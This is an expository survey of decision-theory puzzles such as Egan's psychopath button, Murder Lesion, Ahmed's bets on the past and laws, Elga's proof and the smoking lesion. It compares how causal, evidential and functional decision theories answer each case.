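The seller's scheme is harder for a causal theorist to dismiss than Newcomb's problem as a case no one will ever face, because anyone able to predict CDT agents would have a financial reason to try it.

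### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's 2007 case has no predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Schwarz gives the outcomes these utilities:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
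|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button can't make Paul a psychopath. If he initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he is one, CDT's formula gives pressing a value of 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. An EDT agent takes pressing as strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so he doesn't press.

Egan judged that it would be irrational for Paul to press the button. Informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory, described in *Egan and Agents*, strongly support his judgment. Lewis had accused EDT of an ostrich's policy of managing the news. *Egan and Agents* argues that Paul would be just as much of an ostrich if he pressed and ignored what pressing would tell him about himself.

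Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't tell Paul to press. If pressing were the rational choice and Paul knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press. That would be strong evidence that he was a psychopath, so he could no longer be confident that he wasn't one. He therefore can't simply apply CDT to his initial beliefs. On Schwarz's view, Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. He is then 90% confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, the same as doing nothing.

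Joyce's account reaches the same result, and Levinstein and Soares concede that this brings CDT close to the right answer. But if Paul presses one time in ten, and is a psychopath whenever he presses, he averages −9, while someone who never presses gets 0.

Ahmed raises a different worry about the 90% figure. He asks how Paul could be perfectly indifferent between his options and still be confident that he will do nothing, and suggests that such a person has given up his agency. Schwarz replies that someone who has resolved to take the left of two stacks of hay he likes equally can be confident that he will take it.

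Ahmed thinks a consistent causal theorist has to accept pressing the button, even though he devised the coin case against CDT. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argued that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argued that the intuition against pressing would commit people to intransitive preferences in another case, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

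His 2014 book compares three choices. Button A is Egan's button. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it carries a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence of being a psychopath. Everyone can agree that pressing B is better than doing nothing. If Paul has to press one of the two buttons, pressing A is better by the amount of the fee, whether or not he is a psychopath, so under CDT he should press A. Pressing A beats pressing B, and pressing B beats doing nothing, so it seems that pressing A must beat doing nothing.

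Schwarz rejects the last step because the value of pressing A changes with the alternatives. If Paul has to choose between A and B, he will become confident that he is going to press A, and therefore that he is a psychopath, so he will value pressing A at about −90. In Egan's case the same act is worth 0. If Paul can press A, press B or do nothing, Schwarz again concludes that he will be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. This answers the argument for any causal theorist who lets an agent's beliefs respond to her deliberation, but it means accepting that someone's ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available.

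Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, defends pressing the button. He argues that philosophers have given too much weight to intuitions about Egan's cases, and that causal theorists can justify pressing with the tools they already use for Newcomb's problem. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan evaluates the choice under a description inconsistent with the one CDT uses, so the case isn't a counterexample. But he accepts that it shows CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, and he counts this as a problem.

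FDT's verdict on the psychopath button depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares prefer to say that psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. An FDT agent's procedure determines how she would act, so on this view her graph has an arrow from the procedure's output to her being a psychopath. Setting the output to "press" makes her a psychopath, and she would die, so she doesn't press. Her condition consists partly in what she would do with such a button, even though pressing it doesn't cause the condition, which she may have had from birth.

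Suppose instead that psychopathy is an inborn condition that sometimes takes over a person's behaviour and bypasses her reasoning. Her procedure's output is then no evidence of whether she has it. She would press if her credence *c* in being a psychopath was below 10%, where −90 × *c* + 10 × (1 − *c*) equals zero. This reading fits the story less well, because if agents who reason their way to pressing are usually not psychopaths, it is no longer true that only a psychopath would press.

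### Murder Lesion

A case Joyce discussed in 2012 includes a condition of this kind. As in the better-known smoking lesion, a lesion influences both an act and its outcome. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred, and she cares only about whether shooting would leave her fellow citizens better off. Killing him is worth 10. If she shoots and misses, he will take revenge on the country, which is worth −30. Not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion in 20% of the population steadies people's nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those who don't, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

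Of 100 people, 16 with the lesion and 8 without it shoot, so two-thirds of shooters have the lesion. An EDT agent values shooting at (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, and doesn't shoot.

If a CDT agent starts with a 20% credence that she has the lesion, she values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which favours shooting. But the more confident she is that she will shoot, the more likely it is that she has the lesion. She is indifferent when her credence *c* that she has the lesion is 25%, because −30 × *c* + 10 × (1 − *c*) is then 0.

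Levinstein and Soares say that CDT agents will therefore shoot with 25% probability, however strongly shooting correlates with the lesion, but that figure is exact only if the correlation is perfect. About 5% of people who don't shoot have the lesion, so the agent reaches a 25% credence in the lesion when she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. Their objection still holds, because CDT agents do worse than agents who never shoot and so average 0. If the correlation is nearly perfect, CDT agents shoot about a quarter of the time and average about −7.5. With Joyce's figures, they average about −5.4.

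Levinstein and Soares argue that FDT's graph can't be CDT's graph with the agent's act replaced by the output of her procedure, because a lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs on given inputs. That replacement seems natural because the lesion isn't a copy of the agent or a forecast of her choice, and it would give FDT the same verdict as CDT. If the lesion affects whether people shoot, it must do so by some other route, which the story doesn't specify. A causal theorist doesn't need to know the route, because she intervenes on the act directly.

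Levinstein and Soares describe one way the lesion could affect whether people shoot. Everyone has one of two hard-wired algorithms. People with the lesion have the shooting algorithm with probability *x*, and people without it have the abstaining algorithm with probability *x*. With probability *y*, the shooting algorithm shoots and the abstaining algorithm abstains, whatever FDT recommends. Otherwise, both do what FDT recommends.

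FDT's output affects the outcome only in the remaining 1 − *y* of cases. In those cases the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, since the algorithms pass control to FDT equally often. Outputting "shoot" therefore adds (1 − *y*) × 2 in expectation, while "abstain" adds nothing, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but Levinstein and Soares attribute this to shots that FDT's recommendation couldn't have prevented.

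Joyce's percentages fit this model if *y* is 0.9, *x* is 8/9 and FDT recommends abstaining. If everyone in the population used FDT and it recommended shooting, the rates would rise to 90% with the lesion and 20% without it, and no values of *x* and *y* would restore the original figures. So the statistics must come mainly from people who don't use FDT, and the agent has to decide how far they apply to her. Levinstein and Soares say that, as far as they can tell, no way of completing the story creates a problem for FDT, but they work through only one.

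### Unpredictable agents and revised theories

A causal theorist who doesn't want to defend these losses can argue that a CDT agent would never suffer them, because an agent who reasons herself into indecision is unpredictable. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) develops this reply for an unstable case about insurance. It argues that in any realistic version, reasoning with CDT would end in something equivalent to mental randomization, even if the agent didn't want to randomize. Forbidding her to randomize would then amount to forbidding her to use CDT. The paper leaves open whether the argument also applies to the seller's boxes.

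Oesterheld and Conitzer had already given reasons to doubt that it does. The seller needs only a slight edge. If she can guess which box a buyer will take 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other one. A CDT buyer still sees an expected profit of at least 5 cents in one of the boxes, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. People are at least that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict its choices exactly. If following CDT requires unpredictability, such a program could never follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

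A coin helps the buyer only if he tosses it. CDT never ranks tossing it above the better of the two boxes, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT and still loses money. Even a buyer who always tosses when indifferent can lose, if the seller sees him toss and empties the boxes. Tossing then causes the loss, so CDT recommends against it, which returns him to the original case.

Ratificationism revises CDT by requiring the agent to choose a ratifiable option, which may be a randomized one. This protects the buyer in the seller's original case, because tossing a fair coin between the boxes gives him a 50% chance of $3 for his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer then consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomize, which leaves him with no ratifiable option. If he decides to buy one box, the other is probably full. If he decides to buy neither, both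 are probably full. If he decides to randomize, both are probably empty and he would do better to buy nothing.

Wolfgang Spohn makes a more drastic revision in a 2012 paper arguing that causal decision theorists should one-box. Levinstein and Soares call his theory the one possible exception to their claim that every version of CDT must reject Olympus, and Oesterheld and Conitzer count it among the theories that advise against buying from the seller. It avoids these losses by giving up two-boxing, which most causal theorists want to keep.

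## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Newcomb's predictor, Death and the seller of boxes all forecast the agent's choice, so a causal theorist can ask how they do so. Arif Ahmed devised two cases with no predictor, in which the agent bets on a proposition about the past or about the laws of nature.

### Betting on the Past

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed describes an agent who must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

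| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so it dominates. A CDT agent can't influence the past, so she holds her credence in P fixed and takes Bet 1.

But only two of the four outcomes can happen. The case assumes determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every other time. If the agent takes Bet 1, the past was not such as to cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. An EDT agent compares these two results and takes Bet 2. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Ahmed concludes that the case refutes CDT, because CDT recommends a bet that is certain to lose over one that is certain to win.

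Schwarz doesn't share this judgment. In a blog post on Ahmed's chapter, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he objects to the wording of P. If the past causes the agent to take Bet 2, then she takes it, so P is partly about her present act, which she controls. On that reading, she would make P false by taking Bet 1, and CDT could recommend Bet 2. P causes trouble for CDT only if it is about the past alone, such as the claim that the world was once in a state from which the laws lead to Bet 2. The dominance argument then applies, but the case looks more like Newcomb's problem, and a convinced two-boxer may accept Bet 1.

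### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other case, from 2013, is harder for a two-boxer to accept. In the version in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She has to affirm or deny L, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her. Suppose her credence in L is 99% and her choice is no evidence about L. Then an EDT agent values affirming at 0.99 and denying at 0.01.

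CDT's verdict depends on what would be true if she chose differently. According to David Lewis's influential account, we answer such questions by imagining a world with the same past as ours until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" allows her to act differently. The miracle breaks our laws but not those of the imagined world, which differ slightly from ours, so L is false there.

Suppose L is true and the scientist affirms it. If she had denied it, L would have been false, so denying it would also have been correct. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had affirmed it, L would have been false, so affirming it would have been a mistake too. Finally, suppose L would have been false whatever she did. Then only denying it is correct.

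So denying would be correct whenever affirming would be, and also when L is false. If *x* is her credence that she will affirm L, affirming is worth 0.99 × *x* and denying 0.99 × *x* + 0.01. Denying is ahead by 0.01 whatever *x* is. But if she follows this advice and denies L, she is 99% likely to be wrong.

### Changing the past or changing the laws

The two cases cause trouble for different parts of a causal theory. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), an agent has no causal control over the distant past or the laws, so CDT seems to require her to hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and also suppose that she acts differently.

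Lewis holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary, which leads to the wrong bet on the laws. Cian Dorr (2016) instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On his view, if you had acted differently, the world would always have been slightly different, in microscopic details that nobody cares about. A causal theorist who adopts this view can affirm L. She can also take Bet 2, because P would have been false if she had taken Bet 1.

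Williamson and Sandgren answer with a bet on the past. A scientist must affirm or deny that the universe was once in an exact state H, and she is almost certain that it was. Suppose H is true and she affirms it. On Dorr's view, the past would have been different if she had denied it, so H could have been false and her denial correct. The rest of the argument is the same as for the laws.

| If she had acted differently | Betting on the Past | Bet on the laws | Bet on an exact past state |
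|---|---|---|---|
| The laws would differ (Lewis) | Bet 1 | may deny | affirm |
| The past would differ (Dorr) | Bet 2 | affirm | may deny |

The bet on history seems less damaging to causal decision theory than the bet on the laws. It works only if H describes the universe down to the smallest detail, and nobody has evidence for such a description. A bet that dinosaurs existed would not raise the problem. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a correct theory never gives irrational advice, even in far-fetched cases, and that causal theorists already take Newcomb's problem seriously, although it is far-fetched too.

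### Elga's challenge

Elga (2021), himself a causal theorist, proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no account of supposition can give both the intuitive bet on the laws and two-boxing in a matched Newcomb problem. A better account of supposition therefore cannot give causal theorists the right answer in every case. The proof covers EDT, the standard versions of CDT and any other theory that values an act by the average value of its outcomes on the supposition that the agent performs it.

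Elga's agent faces two problems and has the same credences in both, including that a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right.

In the second problem, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. Suppose she gets $1,000,000 if H is true and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so keeping her hand down dominates raising it, as two-boxing dominates one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

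The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose that she keeps her hand down. D and H can't both be true, so H is at most as probable as the falsehood of D.
3. To endorse D in the first problem, she must find D more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than its falsehood is on the supposition that she doesn't.
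4. It follows that H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand. If the million is large enough relative to the thousand, raising her hand has the higher value in the second problem, and this amounts to one-boxing.

For example, suppose D has a probability of 0.9 of being true if she raises her hand and a probability of 0.1 of being false if she doesn't. Then in the second problem, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000.

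Elga also proves Schwarz's point for any credence in D above one half. If supposing an act left the probabilities of D and H unchanged, the first step would imply that D is no more probable than H, and the second that D is no more probable than not-H. The probability of D would then be at most one half.

Each response open to a causal theorist has a drawback. She could claim that her choice influences which laws hold, perhaps because laws merely summarize everything that happens, including her choice. She could accept one-boxing in Newcomb on the past, as Dorr's view suggests. She could abandon the averaging formula, as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory does. That theory permits both verdicts but faces a proposed counterexample. Or she could use different ways of supposing an act in different problems, but Elga sees no obvious rule for problems that combine the two bets. Elga doesn't choose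 between these options.

### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions the assumption that the agent has the same credences in both problems. The prizes affect what the agent expects to do, which affects her credences about the world, as in Death in Damascus. So although she starts with the same credences in both problems, they may differ by the time she acts.

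In Fusco's example, a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted he would go. He starts 75% confident that he will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As he deliberates in the way Brian Skyrms describes, he becomes surer that he will stay, and he stays.

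Suppose he faces a different predictor, who put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay. Another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she forecast. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends taking the bus. The same initial credences therefore lead to different acts. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of credences supports both of his verdicts at the moment of choice. In Fusco's view, an agent who starts with one set of credences can still reach both verdicts.

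If an agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, the payoffs add up and create a new problem. If she gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down and $2,000 for being right about D, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so a two-boxer can consistently raise it. If being right pays only $100, keeping her hand down still dominates.

This reply requires giving up the idea that a rational agent's beliefs don't depend on the prizes on offer, though Fusco regards the exception as modest. Skyrms's rules keep the Hoboken resident at home because of where he started. Fusco's theory permits him either to stay there for $10 or to reach the $15 in Secaucus through deliberation.

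The bet on the laws poses a larger difficulty. With the past held fixed, denying L stayed 0.01 ahead whatever the scientist expected to do, so a change in her expectations can't lead her to affirm L. Holding the laws fixed solves this, but then Elga's proof rules out two-boxing in Newcomb on the past. Fusco says little about how supposing an act works, and she grants the intuitive bet on the laws for the sake of argument. To derive both affirming L and two-boxing, she seems to need a rule that holds the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second.

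### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Williamson and Sandgren want a causal theorist to be able to hold the laws fixed, and they offer two ways to do this. The first is to allow impossible worlds when working out what would happen. Even if the past and the laws determine that the scientist affirms L, she can still consider a world with the same past and laws in which she denies it. Whether L is true then doesn't depend on what she does, so she should affirm it if her credence in it is above one half. This approach needs a way to rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, and Williamson and Sandgren favor worlds with fewer impossibilities. Otherwise the scientist could consider a world in which she both affirms and denies L, and wins her bet because she affirmed it.

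Williamson and Sandgren instead read the bet as a bet on the actual world. If the scientist had acted differently, the laws would have been different, but L would still be true in the actual world. The bet pays out on that fact, so she should affirm L. This reading avoids impossible worlds, but a critic can specify that the bet is about whatever laws would hold if she acted. Williamson and Sandgren then have to reply that such a bet doesn't present a genuine decision.

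Both repairs bring back the problem with Betting on the Past, because P is now true or false whatever the agent does, so Bet 1 dominates again. An earlier paper, Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), had proposed an addition to CDT that deals with this, called Selective Causal Decision Theory. Before calculating, the agent disregards any outcome that she is certain would require breaking the actual laws, and then, for each act, spreads her credence over the remaining states. In Betting on the Past, this leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb problem, she disregards nothing and takes both boxes.

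In one example, Simone can take a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if a proposition about the past is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that it is true, but she knows that if it is, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. CDT's formula values betting at about $9,900. But given the laws, she can bet only if the proposition is false, and then she loses $10, so she should refuse.

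Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is a form of EDT. They say Simone ignores the car because she can't win it without breaking a law of nature, which makes trying futile, and not because betting would be bad news. Ahmed holds that a theory that ignores such outcomes isn't causal, since causal reasoning is about what would happen if the agent did something she doesn't in fact do. Sandgren and Williamson reply that an agent may rule out some outcomes first and reason causally about the rest.

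Their theory gives up the principle that a rational agent never takes a dominated option. It also has trouble with near-certainty. Suppose the agent in Betting on the Past is only 99% sure that the past and the laws fix her choice. If she may disregard only outcomes that she is certain are unlawful, she goes back to Bet 1 because of this slight doubt, and she can expect to lose about 89 cents if her act matches P 99% of the time. Sandgren and Williamson reply that winning the $10 is now unlikely rather than impossible, and that causal theorists already take unlikely outcomes into account. They also consider letting her disregard outcomes that are very probably unlawful, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and they leave the question open.

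### Does the agent have a choice?

Some causal theorists reply that an agent in Betting on the Past has no decision to make. Jordan Howard Sobel, who worried more broadly about whether prediction leaves room for choice, argued in 1988 that the agent can't consistently think both acts are open to her. If this is right, CDT gives her no advice, so it can't be faulted for giving bad advice.

Sandgren and Williamson point out that this reasoning would apply to every choice in a deterministic world, including whether to carry an umbrella. The agent in Betting on the Past knows that the past settles which bet she will take, but she doesn't know which one, so she still has something to deliberate about. Ahmed adds that decision theory should apply to the choices people actually face, even if those choices are not free in the sense that determinism rules out.

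In James Joyce's more careful version (2016), the trouble arises only if each state in the agent's decision table entails a single act. She can decide whether to take an umbrella by considering rain and no rain, since each leaves both acts open. In Betting on the Past, her winnings depend on a proposition that settles her act, so she can't avoid states that entail a single act. Joyce thinks she is then finding out what she will do rather than choosing it.

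Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts.

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

In every state, the agent has two acts left, so she does face a decision. She can never win the $100, and A otherwise pays nothing, while B and C each pay $10 in both states that allow them. Advising her to choose B or C is plainly better than giving no advice. This is a strong reply to the claim that decision theory must stay silent whenever a state of the world settles something about the agent's act. But Joyce could still hold that an agent has no choice when each state leaves only one act.

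### What functional decision theory would have to say

Whether L is true doesn't seem to depend on what an FDT agent's decision procedure outputs, so she should affirm L. P is a harder case, because the distant past contains no implementation of her procedure.

But P is about what the past leads to. Working that out from the exact state of the world in 1900 would require computing everything that followed, including the agent's deliberation, so P depends on the output of her procedure, much as a calculator's display depends on a sum. She could suppose a different output while holding the laws and the exact state of 1900 fixed, changing only what they jointly entail. She would take Bet 2 and affirm both the laws and the exact past state. In Newcomb on the past she would raise her hand, which is not an objection to a theory that already recommends one-boxing.

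These verdicts are attractive, but they depend on supposing that a past state and a set of laws entail something they don't entail. FDT has no general account of such counterpossible suppositions. The verdict on P may also depend on how P is described. Suppose that P simply lists every past state that leads to Bet 2, particle by particle, without mentioning where those states lead. Whether the actual past is on the list then no longer seems to depend on the agent's procedure. If her graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to the list, FDT recommends Bet 1, and she loses $1.

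Yudkowsky and Soares have no section on these bets in their paper, and nobody appears to have published an FDT graph for them. In a recent post, *pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory 1*, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT concedes that the theory may be under-defined and proposes more precise variants. To give a verdict on Betting on the Past, any such variant would need a rule for when a fact about the past depends on a procedure that nobody had run at the time.

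## Correlations that come from a common cause

Ahmed's bets tie an agent's act to the rest of the world through the laws of nature. Most everyday correlations come instead from a common cause, a third factor that produces both the act and the outcome.

The best-known test problem of this kind is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980). An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get it only 1% of the time. She can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

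### Newcomb's problem with the names changed

Gibbard and Harper saw that a change of names turns Newcomb's problem into a case like this one.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| A disposition to take both boxes | The lesion |
| A disposition to take one box | No lesion |
| The box is full | She doesn't die of cancer |
| The box is empty | She dies of cancer |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
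| Taking only the opaque box | Refraining |

If 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have the lesion, the probabilities also match those in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent then expects $990,000 from refraining and $11,000 from smoking, so she refrains. She would do the same with a much weaker correlation, as long as smokers were more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

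A CDT agent smokes. Her credence that she will get cancer is the same whichever act she supposes, so smoking is always worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and not smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think she can take one box and smoke. FDT's graph for the smoking lesion, unlike its graph for Newcomb's problem, has no arrow from the output of her decision procedure to the outcome she cares about, because the growth of a tumour doesn't involve predicting her decision.

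As in Murder Lesion, the problem needs an account of how a lesion could affect the choice of someone who follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion change her preferences, which are an input to the procedure. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it value smoking at −$1. The agent doesn't know which preferences she has. If her credence in the lesion is *p*, setting the output of the smoke-loving version to "smoke" doesn't change *p*. It affects her payoff only if she has the lesion, in which case her expected payoff rises from $10,000 to $11,000. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000.

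They support the distinction with a test that doesn't rely on FDT. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The other is to refuse to smoke, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first because it causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and turn down the second because it does nothing for her health. So even under CDT, there is a difference between the predictor and the lesion. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that the difference stops mattering once the predictor has left.

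### An agent who knows what she wants

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in the 1980s by arguing that the lesion gets people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices a craving, or "tickle", for a cigarette already has the evidence that smoking would have given her. Suppose the craving makes her 95% confident that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then about 94% whether or not she smokes, so refraining is worth $59,000 and smoking $60,000. An EDT agent who knows her own desires therefore smokes.

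Vassend (2022) explains this "tickle defense" in statistical terms in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer is a confounder, a variable that makes two others correlate although neither affects the other. Among people who have the gene, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same holds among people who don't. The gene leads to smoking through the craving, so holding the craving fixed removes the correlation just as holding the gene fixed would.

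The defense is a problem for anyone who favors EDT because it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the defense also leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes there. An agent who knows her beliefs, her desires and the rule she follows can work out what she is going to do, and so what the predictor forecast, before she does it. Her act then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. But this assumes that she can predict her decision before she finishes deliberating. A predictor who has modelled her whole deliberation may know something that she hasn't yet learned by introspection.

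Eells also objected that the smoking lesion is contrived, because it requires agents to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the case is also unfair to EDT. If the agent lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't correlate with the lesion. Her statistics can be accurate only if the people around her decide in some other way and she doesn't know it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. This fits awkwardly with their abstract, which lists the smoking lesion among the cases where FDT does better than EDT. They base their case against EDT on XOR blackmail instead, where self-knowledge doesn't help.

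### Solomon, chewing gum and chocolate

In Gibbard and Harper's 1978 example, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife but fears a revolt. He has read that kings are either charismatic or uncharismatic and can't change this as adults. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom face a successful revolt. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often face one, but the cause is their sneaky bearing, not their injustice. Solomon doesn't know which kind of king he is. An EDT agent would leave the woman alone, because sending for her would be unjust and therefore evidence that he is uncharismatic. Under CDT, fear of revolt gives him no reason to hold back.

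Whether self-knowledge helps Solomon depends on how a lack of charisma leads to injustice. If it gives kings unjust desires, his desire for the woman is already evidence that he lacks charisma. But it might instead make kings quick to give in to desires that all kings have, in which case giving in would provide new evidence. A defender of EDT can reply that Solomon gets this evidence earlier, when he notices which way he is leaning, and that sending for her adds nothing. This reply is plausible if he is reflective, but less so if he is impulsive.

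Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, replaces the lesion with a gene that makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. In this version, chewing gum protects against abscesses. Suppose that 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers with the gene die of an abscess, compared with 8% and 11% of those without it. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with only 15% of non-chewers. An EDT agent who looks only at these totals gives up gum and so raises her risk.

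If the gene works by making people like gum, the agent can solve the problem by accounting for how much she likes it. Her choice to chew then doesn't change her credence that she carries the gene, and chewing lowers her risk whatever that credence is. If it is 95%, chewing lowers the risk from about 95% to 85%. If the gene instead makes people chew absent-mindedly, without any craving, the statistics describe people who never decided to chew, and it isn't clear that they apply to someone who is deciding whether to chew.

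In Huw Price's *Egan and Agents*, a chocoholic named Coco must decide whether to eat chocolate. A bodily state that precedes migraines makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate doesn't cause the migraines. On the usual understanding, EDT recommends that Coco abstain. This may be the easiest case for self-knowledge, because a craving for chocolate is hard to miss. Coco normally has the evidence before he opens the packet, so eating the chocolate adds little. Price disputes that EDT gives the bad advice.

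*Egan and Agents* offers a repair for the case where Coco's act would still be evidence. Suppose he would be 90% confident that he is in the bodily state if he ate the chocolate and 20% confident if he didn't. To apply EDT, he has to imagine both acts. If he is in the state, imagining that he refrains gives him a low credence in something true. If he isn't, imagining that he eats gives him a high credence in something false. Either way, one of the two imagined acts misleads him. An agent who can foresee this should pretend that his credence in the state is the same for both acts, and Coco then eats the chocolate. The repair works, but it requires Coco to know that the state is causally independent of his act, and EDT was supposed to work without such knowledge.

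### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which self-knowledge makes things worse for an agent, who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. The ray would be a common cause of her act and her bill.

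Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray must have been responsible, and she ends up $900 poorer. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, and her belief is accurate, since she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. CDT and FDT agents don't let the choice affect their credence in a ray, so they take the $100.

Knowing her own motives doesn't remove this correlation, because the ray bypasses her motives. The more certain she is that she intends to take the $1, the more certain she can be that only a ray would make her take the $100.

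The example is less damaging to EDT than it looks, because it depends on her already expecting to take the $1. If she starts out expecting to take the $100, then taking the $1 is evidence of a ray, and EDT tells her to take the $100. Suppose a ray strikes one time in a million. EDT recommends the $1 only if she initially gives herself less than about nine chances in a million of deciding on the $100. An agent who likes money and has no strange beliefs about herself would never start with an estimate that low. The case does show that under EDT, an absurd belief about one's own behaviour can lead an agent to act in the way that confirms it, while under CDT or FDT she would act against the belief and prove it false.

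### A system best left alone

In the cases so far, a defender of EDT looks for something to hold fixed, such as a craving. Vassend's article in the philosophy journal *Ergo* argues that this method can't handle some ordinary choices that have nothing to do with predictors or lesions. Your computer works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby. The sensible course is to leave it alone and go to a film. You can reach this conclusion without any exact probabilities from two claims:

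1. Leaving the computer alone won't affect how likely it is to work.
2. Tinkering with it will make it less likely to work.

In Vassend's worked example, a system has a component U that is in one of two states, each about equally likely. U influences a second component, X, and the system works if and only if their states match. When nobody interferes, they match, say, 95% of the time. You can force X into its first state, force it into its second state, or do nothing. Forcing X cuts the influence of U on X, so they match only if U happens to be in the state you picked, which has a probability of about 50%. CDT represents doing nothing as making no intervention, which leaves the probability at 95%.

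Vassend takes "no effect" under EDT to mean that the outcome is as probable given the act as it is overall. The overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each of the three acts, weighted by how likely each act is. If the probability given doing nothing equals that average, the probabilities given the two kinds of tinkering can't both be below it. So EDT can accept that doing nothing has no effect, or that each kind of tinkering makes the outcome less likely, but not both claims together. Conditioning on a confounder doesn't help, because the example has none.

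The proof has one gap because it multiplies each inequality by the weight of the act, which preserves a strict inequality only if the weight is above zero. If all the weight falls on doing nothing, the average equals the probability given doing nothing and the claims are consistent, but this exception doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

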